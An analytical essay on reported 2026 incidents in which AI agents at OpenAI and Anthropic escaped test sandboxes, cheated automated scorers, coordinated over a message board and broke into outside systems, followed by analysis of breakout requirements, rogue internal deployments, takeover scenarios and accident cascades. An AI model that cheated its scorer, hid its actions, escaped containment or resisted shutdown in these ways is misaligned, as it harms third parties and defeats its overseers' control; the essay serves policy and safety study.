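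The missed warnings are harder to interpret. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a quicker response, but it hasn't explained why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. Perhaps they were under pressure to keep work moving, or perhaps they had seen agents misbehave harmlessly so often that one more case looked routine. Only the first explanation would support the argument that competition leads companies to take risks. The New York Times report of dismissed safety warnings at OpenAI points towards that explanation, but it doesn't concern this decision.

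Anthropic has given better evidence that speed was a problem. It admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, and it found faults in more than 10% of them, some of which let a model cheat. To see what such faults do, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. A company in less of a hurry would have had time to vet its tasks. However, Anthropic itself called the halt, three months before the scandal.

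#### Investigators with limited access

The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that one of these models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers had no access to the internal model that powered 95% of the agents.

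OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) lists other questions that were outside the scope, including how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. These questions matter most for deciding whether weak checks were to blame. As a result, almost everything known about the alarms OpenAI ignored comes from OpenAI itself.

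OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the gaps they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they say they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have depended on an invitation.

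OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the events "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it received much fuller data. If OpenAI had stuck to the original plan, the public might have a wrong account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic has since given METR better terms, with eight weeks, an option to extend, and permission for employees to share confidential information. But the company still sets the terms. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's separate review of its August risk report, although it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

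OpenAI has also not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Without them, outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the test.

#### Authorities that arrived late

Governments learned about the danger after it had passed. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's admission, and its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic came later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

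The companies notified their victims fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days. The longer delay came earlier, in the weeks or months before the companies knew. A strict notification deadline would have made little difference, because it would have run only from the time they found out.

### Or were they ordinary security failures?

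Anthropic made the best case for this view in July. It described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The model had been told to break into a target and had also been told, falsely, that nothing it could reach was real. It used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and never deliberately tried to escape. The most recent model stopped when it realised the truth. On this reading, the incidents happened because somebody forgot to close a connection, and closing it would fix the problem.

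Six weeks later Anthropic largely withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model a single piece of that evidence on its own, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whichever way allowed it to carry on, and that it pursued its task recklessly.

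The reruns also made the July account less encouraging. When researchers restarted the third model shortly before the point where it had stopped, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping in the real incident may have been luck.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and its two successors did so in about 30%. Anthropic suspects that better training is responsible. XenoSpectrum reports that the company and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from newer models being better at noticing that they are being tested. If it comes from noticing the test, the 30% rate is weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

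Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed, and this security explanation seems plainly true. The models also stuck to their assigned tasks, worked alone, and did not try to hide what they had done. But a better-behaved model would also have prevented the harm.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Its sandbox was closed, and the agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The episode also does not look like the outlier OpenAI calls it. The company blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and agents that led one another astray, but impossible tasks are common in training, OpenAI deliberately trains for persistence, and agents had been writing to one another since May. The agents also recovered their access within days when the company cut it off in early July. In Axios' *AI's agent containment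 problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

Defenders of the present system can also point out that the companies disclosed what happened. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and its victims would probably never have known otherwise. OpenAI published a 37-page report and funded much of the outside investigation by providing computing time. These disclosures are unusually frank for companies that have just had a serious accident.

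OpenAI's frankness had limits, however. It could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and had evidence that led back to OpenAI. On 29 July Hugging Face published a detailed 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune (2026) noted. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first statement was a public relations announcement first and an apology second. That seems harsh on the later technical report, but a statement about a dangerously capable model does also advertise the model.

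### Which check would have caught what?

An auditor who asked OpenAI which monitors it had and what work each one covered would have found that some were missing. The White House accord calls for such an auditor, but companies signed it only in September. The auditor would also have had to regard a sandboxed test as dangerous, and few people did. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its defences and admits that it still overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders. Two leading developers and a specialist testing firm missed this danger, so an auditor might well have missed it too.

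**The ignored alarms.** No law in force clearly required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May or June, since nobody had been hurt. If California's law had covered near misses, a report on the 27 June alarm would have been due within 15 days, on 12 July, the day after agents started running commands at Hugging Face. Under the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have chosen, it would have been due on 30 June. A report on the first sighting in late May would have reached California about a month before the attack. But the state office that receives these reports can't order a company to stop anything, and the people writing the report would not yet have seen why the message board mattered.

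**The restart on 7 July** looks like the best opportunity anyone missed. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. If someone outside the team had been required to approve a restart after a serious incident, the tests might have been delayed long enough for the May sightings to come to light. No existing law requires such approval. OpenAI has since written rules on who can approve a restart, but those people are all its own employees.

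Almost any inspection would have found the **open connections at Irregular**. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have been enough. A licence for testing firms, or a condition in their contracts, could require this check before each test, and Anthropic now asks for it. It is the cheapest improvement on the list and needs the least from government.

An inspector could not have listed software flaws that nobody had discovered, but could have asked what would happen if a shared service failed and whether any other safeguard was in place. Since the breach, OpenAI has advised using several independent controls and never relying on just one.

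**The training that rewarded cheating.** OpenAI found the pattern only by searching old transcripts for it. An outside evaluator would have needed the same transcripts, a lot of computing power and a good idea of what to look for, and few have all three. Even Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

In the test with permitted internet access, the tester was a government institute that found and reported the problem itself, so a regulator would have added little. Staff watching live with the power to stop the test might have cut it short. Before allowing internet access, Anthropic now discusses with testers whether they can reliably monitor a test live and stop it.

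The AI Kill Switch Act, the first bill to cite the Hugging Face attack, would not have covered it. Two members of Congress introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered them to, but OpenAI could already stop its tests and had not decided to do so. The bill would also require reports of certain incidents, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which excludes the attack.

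The most important check was Hugging Face's security team, which stopped the intrusion, made it public, and provided evidence that confirmed OpenAI's suspicion about its own agents. OpenAI's admission then prompted Anthropic's search, and METR's request for transcripts turned up the incident from January. All of this began with a victim that was skilled enough to notice an intruder and willing to say so publicly, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed nothing.

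## Could an AI system escape and stay beyond control?

Hugging Face locked the last of OpenAI's agents out of its servers two days after they first ran commands there. For a breakout to last, a copy of the model would also have needed to run where its developer couldn't switch it off, with computing power and either money or stolen resources to keep it going. It would have needed to survive attempts by people who found it to shut it down, and to have some reason to carry on after its original task was over.

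A failure at any of these points ends the breakout. A system with a 50% chance at each would get past all four about 6% of the time, while one with an 80% chance at each would succeed about 41% of the time. A model that gets moderately better at everything can therefore become much more dangerous. Skill at hacking helps with the first three points. The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone. If one run in 10,000 led to a breakout, a company that did 10,000 independent runs would have a 63% chance of at least one. These probabilities are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real ones.

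### Getting a copy out

When an AI agent breaks into another company's server, the model that chooses its actions still runs on the developer's computers and sends its commands from there. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI's agents worked this way throughout the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, most of them stopped at once, including those coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, nobody knows why they stopped. If the agents had had a copy of their model running elsewhere, they could have continued.

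To make such a copy, an agent would need the model's trained parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, fills a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the parameters at 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take three months. A cap like this works even against a very capable model, as long as the model cannot get into the system that enforces it.

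Open-weight models remove the obstacle, because an agent built on one can start on a rented machine. If open models keep catching up with closed ones, any ability closed models have now will eventually be available outside any developer's control.

### Computing power and money

Holding a terabyte of parameters in memory would take at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and more realistically 16. Renting 16 chips at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $420,000 a year, which a successful criminal could afford. In a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, METR estimated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they had 5% of the market in business email fraud, where criminals trick companies into paying them. That estimate assumes the agents could compete with experienced human fraudsters. METR also found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying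 on a large scale.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, separately measured the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, copying its parameters out, setting itself up on new computers and staying there. Five models attempted 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up agents that would last. AISI concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating. By December 2025 it had reported success rates above 60% for two newer models on tests of this kind, though it still thought they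 would probably fail in real conditions.

An agent that can break into computers does not have to rent them or prove its identity. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a sandbox on Modal and used logins at Hugging Face without paying for either.

### Breaking into a defended network

The latest evidence on stealing access comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which is harder, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to see whether a model could find its own way into a network when nobody had planted a route for it.

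The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic, and runs software on its machines that blocks known kinds of attack. Each agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and it had to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
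|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run through the test range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, never succeeded on the test.

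*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own hardware, which is unusual today. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. However, the models worked without human help, and AISI thinks bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve the results.

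The test's most important limitation as evidence about a breakout is that it had no security team. Each run ended when the agent gained administrator control, so nobody tried to remove it afterwards. The test is good evidence that a model can break into other people's computers cheaply, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could keep control of them.

GPT-6 Astra did less well in a second test, which used real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what an AI model finds difficult.

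### Surviving the response

Whether a breakout lasts depends on how fast copies spread compared with how fast people remove them. Suppose 100 copies are running and they set up 50% more each week. If companies and police shut down 40% of all copies at the end of each week, the total shrinks by 10% a week, and about 12 copies remain after 20 weeks. If they shut down only 30%, the total grows by 5% a week and reaches about 265 in the same period. A slightly weaker response can therefore determine whether the outbreak dies out. Defenders can also cancel cloud accounts, freeze payments and repair the flaws that let the copies in, but a dozen well-hidden copies could start the outbreak again.

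In July, the agents coped badly after Hugging Face locked them out. Wijk and colleagues describe one that found its access had expired, considered how to renew it, and decided to wait. Another mistook the lockout for an overloaded service. A third noticed that a stolen login no longer worked and posted a note telling the others.

After 13 July, later agents found the message board again and adopted practices they saw there, such as signing messages to prove who had written them. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk, reports that agents that had played no part in the attack, running in a separate test, found keys the earlier group had left in a shared store and used them to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. Stopping every running agent may therefore not be enough if later agents can find what the earlier ones stole.

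The cluster break-in also suggests an easier route to a breakout, because agents inside an AI company don't need to copy the parameters out or find computers to run them on. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and remove them. It expected the likely robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

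This fits the International AI Safety Report's view that AI systems could not yet run on their own for long enough, but both assessments predate the July attack and the Astra models. METR's arrangement with the companies also had weaknesses. Any company could leave without the public knowing, and METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were not central to its assessment and that it could not firmly defend. If these weaknesses distorted the report, they probably made the companies look better than they were.

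A rogue deployment inside a company becomes a breakout only if it can keep staff from noticing it or switching it off. Until then it is a containment failure, because the staff control the building and the power supply. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence was "totally consistent" with agents having set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July, according to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*. That evidence could hardly rule the possibility out, because the records that outsiders examined mostly stop on 13 July. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, but outsiders cannot check that either. Weak checks matter more here than at any other stage, because people outside the company would see no sign of a deployment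 hidden in its own data centre.

### A reason to persist

The record of 2026 shows agents that cheat at tasks to get a good score, rather than agents that seek their own survival. Once a cheating agent gets its score, it has nothing left to do, so it has no lasting reason to stay beyond human control. An agent that sought its own survival would have such a reason, because it would try to keep running whatever its task was, and even if it had none.

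Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. They sorted the reasons the agents gave into seven overlapping categories, none of which was survival:

- 97 wanted information about the automatic scorer, or access to it;
- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details more broadly;
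- 44 were exploring whatever they came across;
- 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour;
- 25 hoped to reset the program they had to attack;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

An AI model sorted the agents, and the researchers had no time to check its work in detail. But a modest error rate would hardly change the result, since almost every agent fell into the first category.

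Some agents gave up their own runs so that others could learn how to cheat. One, which still had a very large budget, worried that the experiment would ruin its chance of success. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed because it thought its chance was already close to zero. An agent determined to survive would not have done this. That is only partly reassuring, because a group whose members will end their own runs for a shared project may be harder to stop than one whose members protect themselves. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), analysts thought the agents' coordination significantly increased the risk of AI escaping human control.

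80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that the cheating fits what developers reward in training. METR had already found before July that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways.

Cheating can also give an agent a temporary reason to avoid being shut down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the model would have resisted being turned off if that would have prevented it from getting a good score. In laboratory experiments, some models have resisted shutdown or evaded monitoring when doing so helped them finish a task. This motive would normally end with the task, but it could last for years if the task had no natural end, such as running a business or improving a model.

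AI models may be becoming less likely to break into systems without permission, even as they become more capable of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI is assessing its own product, and a lower rate of misbehaviour could still mean more incidents if the company runs many more agents.

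### How far did July go?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, wrote in a personal essay published that week that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, not estimating a probability. In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scorer and hide what they had done. They cooperated better, had more ambitious and longer-term aims, and would go further to deceive.

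Cotra thought that another jump of this size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a covert deployment running inside their company. She expected frontier agents to be able to set one up within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The agents could then bring newer, more capable models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As staff handed over more of their work, the group could come to control the company and the company's next models, which governments and armies might by then depend on.

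The first step of this scenario is a testable forecast, and METR's report and Zero Energy both make it more plausible. The later steps are much more speculative, and they could be far harder than the early ones because nobody can measure how far away a takeover is.

Others think such language exaggerates what happened. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system let them do. The security company Recorded Future blames governance and criticizes inflated claims in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control, and regards the July agents as merely misbehaving. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research,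 takes a middle position, telling Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals of its own.

Like the sceptics, Cotra found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and nobody claims that a model had escaped its servers. The sceptics could once have argued that the agents had limited ability because, as an expert told Scientific American, they invented no wholly new method of hacking. That argument has weakened since December, because the models in Zero Energy ran their own experiments and built their own tools, neither of which AISI had seen in its earlier simulations.

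Cotra and the sceptics differ about motive. The sceptics think a model that cheats at a test has no plan to take anything over. Cotra's scenario can start without such a plan, as long as the cheating becomes larger, more patient and more deceptive. The events of July lend her some support, because agents gave up their own chances for a project that would outlive them.

The deeper disagreement is about how well people will respond. If the July incident was a failure of governance, then proper isolation, monitoring and someone in charge would prevent the next one. Cotra doubts that people will get another warning as clear, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could gloss over the problem. Hugging Face removed the agents within days, and the agents had made little effort to hide from people. But OpenAI missed several earlier signs and had another containment failure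 in September, after its repairs, so its record alone is weak grounds for confidence in the human response.

### Losing control without an escape

The last part of Cotra's scenario, in which people hand over their work, could happen without any rogue agents. People have control in name only when they still sign every decision but can no longer judge or refuse it. Suppose an official approves benefit decisions that an AI system drafts. In the first year the official gets 50 a day, which leaves almost ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The system works well, so the office gives it more cases and doesn't replace colleagues who retire. After five years the official still approves each decision, as the law requires, but now gets 2,000 a day, which leaves about 14 seconds for each.

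People could also lose control to AI gradually, without any of the four requirements for a breakout being met. The AI systems would need no stolen copy, money or wish to survive, and may do exactly what their owners ask. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over those roles, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if nobody had decided to abandon them. Competition would speed this up, because organisations that kept slower human decision-makers would lose ground to those that replaced them.

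There is little direct evidence for this route, because no country has yet gone far along it. The investigation of the July incident offers a small example. Wijk and colleagues had too little time to read all the agents' records, so they relied on an AI model they did not fully trust. They depended on the model but had not lost control of it, because with several more months they could have read much more themselves.

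Slow changes can leave time to correct them, but only while people who know how to do the work are still available. An office that notices its mistakes could then hire people again, and a country that distrusts one system could buy another.

Checks built around incidents would probably miss this gradual loss of control. A reporting deadline has to run from a specific date, but there is no single day when an official's approval becomes a formality. An auditor would instead have to ask, for example, how long the office could keep paying benefits with the AI system switched off.

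## How could an AI accident become a catastrophe without an escape?

An AI system can do damage using only the access its owners gave it. In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro destroyed a live system and caused a 13-hour outage, according to AI Digests (2026), a news summary that draws partly on the Financial Times. The engineer using it had broader access than the job needed. Amazon called the outage "extremely limited" because it affected one service in one region and no customer complained. Afterwards, the company required a colleague's review for access to live systems. AI Digests takes this as a sign that the problem went beyond one wrong setting, though the new rule could also have been ordinary caution.

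Kiro's error was nowhere near a catastrophe. Such an error becomes much more dangerous if the system acts very fast, if many copies share the same flaw, if other systems depend on it, or if people can no longer step in.

### How a small error grows

A fast response matters because harm builds up until somebody stops the system. A faulty system that does $10 million of damage a minute would do $50 million in five minutes and $600 million in an hour. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may shorten the time available for a response and make failures harder to fix.

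Shared flaws change the pattern of accidents more than their average number. Suppose 500 hospitals each use a different dosing program, and each program has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault in any year. On average, five hospitals a year have a fault, and their neighbours can take their patients. If all 500 use the same program, the average is still five a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 no hospital has a fault, and in the remaining year all 500 have it at once. Products from different companies can share a flaw this way if the companies build them on the same frontier model.

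Links between systems let one failure cause others. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, a single fault leads to an average of two failures in total. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or more the failures may not stop by themselves. Chin gives the example of a highly optimised global supply chain, in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops and a disproportionate collapse. Every part of such a supply chain may work as its maker intended, so a court or regulator may find nobody to blame.

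People may be unable to step in because events move too fast, they have too many decisions to review, or they no longer know how to do the work, like the staff of the benefits office that depends on its AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action is not much of a solution. They expect the person either to approve actions without really checking them or to lose out to a faster and less safe competitor. They prefer automatic limits, and monitoring that calls a person only when something unusual happens.

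Staff may also lose time working out what has gone wrong. If a network fails, they need to know whether the cause is a bad update, an attacker or a malfunctioning agent, because each calls for a different response.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 Flash Crash in American stock markets showed how an automatic limit can work. The trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they reacted to each other faster than people could follow. The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs it from trading records and quotes the official timeline. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, described the last half-second of the fall.

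| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second; the exchange's system paused trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price steadied |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
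| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price, and most shares had recovered |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next, and if a panic raised the volume to 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200. This rule makes sense if high volume means many people want to buy. That afternoon, volume rose to nearly eight times its earlier level while buyers were disappearing. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1%. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

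Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These firms took the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could reach them, which pushed the price down further. The fall then spread to individual shares, where many small investors had left instructions to sell if the price dropped.

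The exchange's computer ended the fall in the E-mini by pausing trading for five seconds. Neither the seller nor anyone at the exchange had to notice the problem or decide to act. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that such pauses work because they make traders respond together instead of trying to act before everyone else. But this pause covered only the futures market, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

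The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, acted within five weeks. On 10 June the SEC (2010) approved a rule requiring exchanges to pause trading in any covered share whose price moves by 10% or more within five minutes. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a second round of rules, from May 2012, which block trades in a share after a large and sudden price move and revise the conditions for halting the whole market.

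#### Knight Capital, two years later

Rules did not prevent the next accident, at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight installed new software incorrectly, which set off a defective function it had left in its order system for years. The system no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

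Knight's staff had a chance to stop this before it started. According to the SEC (2013), an internal system sent employees 97 emails that identified an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. OpenAI's staff also had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

A 2010 SEC rule already required firms like Knight to control the risks of their market access. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, for instance by having no adequate control to compare the orders leaving its system with those coming in. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the accident.

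The SEC also criticised Knight for mainly checking that its existing controls worked instead of asking what could go wrong with the order system. The auditors that AI companies promised under the White House accord could make the same mistake, because their task is to assess the controls a company already has.

Neither event was a catastrophe. Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes probably have little effect on how well markets work. Knight's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, and the company bore it itself. Finance is also a poor guide to accidents that kill people, because prices can recover in half an hour.

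### Are Eurasia Group's examples plausible?

Bremmer and Kupchan's examples of what might go wrong differ a lot in how an accident would unfold and how bad it could get.

**Trading agents** have the clearest precedent. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that their work shows how "unrelated trading algorithms" can cascade into an event that affects the whole financial system. This is almost exactly what Bremmer and Kupchan feared. Exchanges now pause trading after sudden price moves, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash should do limited damage. A slower accident would worry a regulator more. If thousands of AI agents spent a year buying the same overpriced loans, no price would move 10% in five minutes, and the trouble would show only when they all tried to sell.

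A regulator who tested each trading agent alone would miss the danger if the agents followed each other's example, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But OpenAI's agents shared a message board and had similar impossible tasks, while rival banks have reasons to keep their agents apart.

**Supply chains** move more slowly, which gives people time. Suppose an AI system misreads demand and stops ordering insulin for two weeks. A wholesaler with three weeks of stock will run low but keep its customers supplied. One that has used AI forecasts to cut its stock to three days will run out in the first week. The AI system would have both caused the error and helped remove the reserve that would have contained it. Such a shortage is plausible, but many people would die only if the product had no substitute and staff could not quickly order it some other way.

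AI failures in **health care** could pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it got credit in the tests for predicting something doctors already knew.

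If a faulty AI tool caused one extra death a year in each of 500 hospitals, 500 people would die each year, but no single hospital could tell the extra death from bad luck. Only someone who compared records across many hospitals would find the pattern. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents would help little, because developers can't report deaths they don't know about.

**Weapons** get the least explanation from Bremmer and Kupchan, who write only that integrating AI into weapons systems will bring autonomous warfare closer. In one possible accident, similar to the flash crash, two armies' systems might respond to each other's movements faster than commanders could understand them, so that each side took the other's reaction for an attack. The futures exchange could stop the E-mini's fall because every trade went through its computers, but two armies' actions don't pass through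 any institution that could halt them.

The United States and China have agreed to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear weapons, but AI could still be used to gather and interpret the information that a president would use to decide. The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI is entering military decision-making and other work related to nuclear stability. For military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons, it recommends independent review, records that auditors can inspect, and tests of how people actually work with the system. War is the only one of these examples in which an accident could readily kill millions. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to assess, because armed forces keep their capabilities secret.

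Bremmer and Kupchan's other example, models that learn to manipulate their human operators on behalf of rogue actors, is misuse, not an accident. They also expected data centres to strain the American grid and raise the risk of power cuts, particularly in places such as Texas and the Washington area. That would not be an AI accident either, because the strain comes from how much power data centres consume, and a cluster of new steelworks could cause the same problem.

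### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-developed reasons to doubt that accidents like these will become catastrophic. They compare AI to electricity or the internet, and argue that it may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They think both the benefits and the risks come mostly from using AI, not from inventing it. A laboratory might double a model's abilities in a month without making hospitals any more dangerous, because hospitals take years to change how they work.

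"AI as Normal Technology" cites evidence that adoption is slow where errors can do serious harm. One review covered about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the type of model behind modern chatbots. More generally, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

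Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that existing safety rules apply whether or not a product contains AI. The Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and aviation regulators have held AI to the industry's usual standards. When a new danger appears, governments can add rules, such as the trading pauses that followed the flash crash. The third part of the argument is resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. Engineers can give a program only the access it needs, make it return to a safe state when it fails, and keep a spare for any critical part.

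The argument about adoption is strong for systems that an institution decides to buy. Bremmer and Kupchan's own report a year later supports it, finding that models were still too unreliable for uses where mistakes have serious consequences. But the sepsis tool is an awkward example. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why hospitals are right to adopt AI slowly, yet hospitals were already using it when its failures became known.

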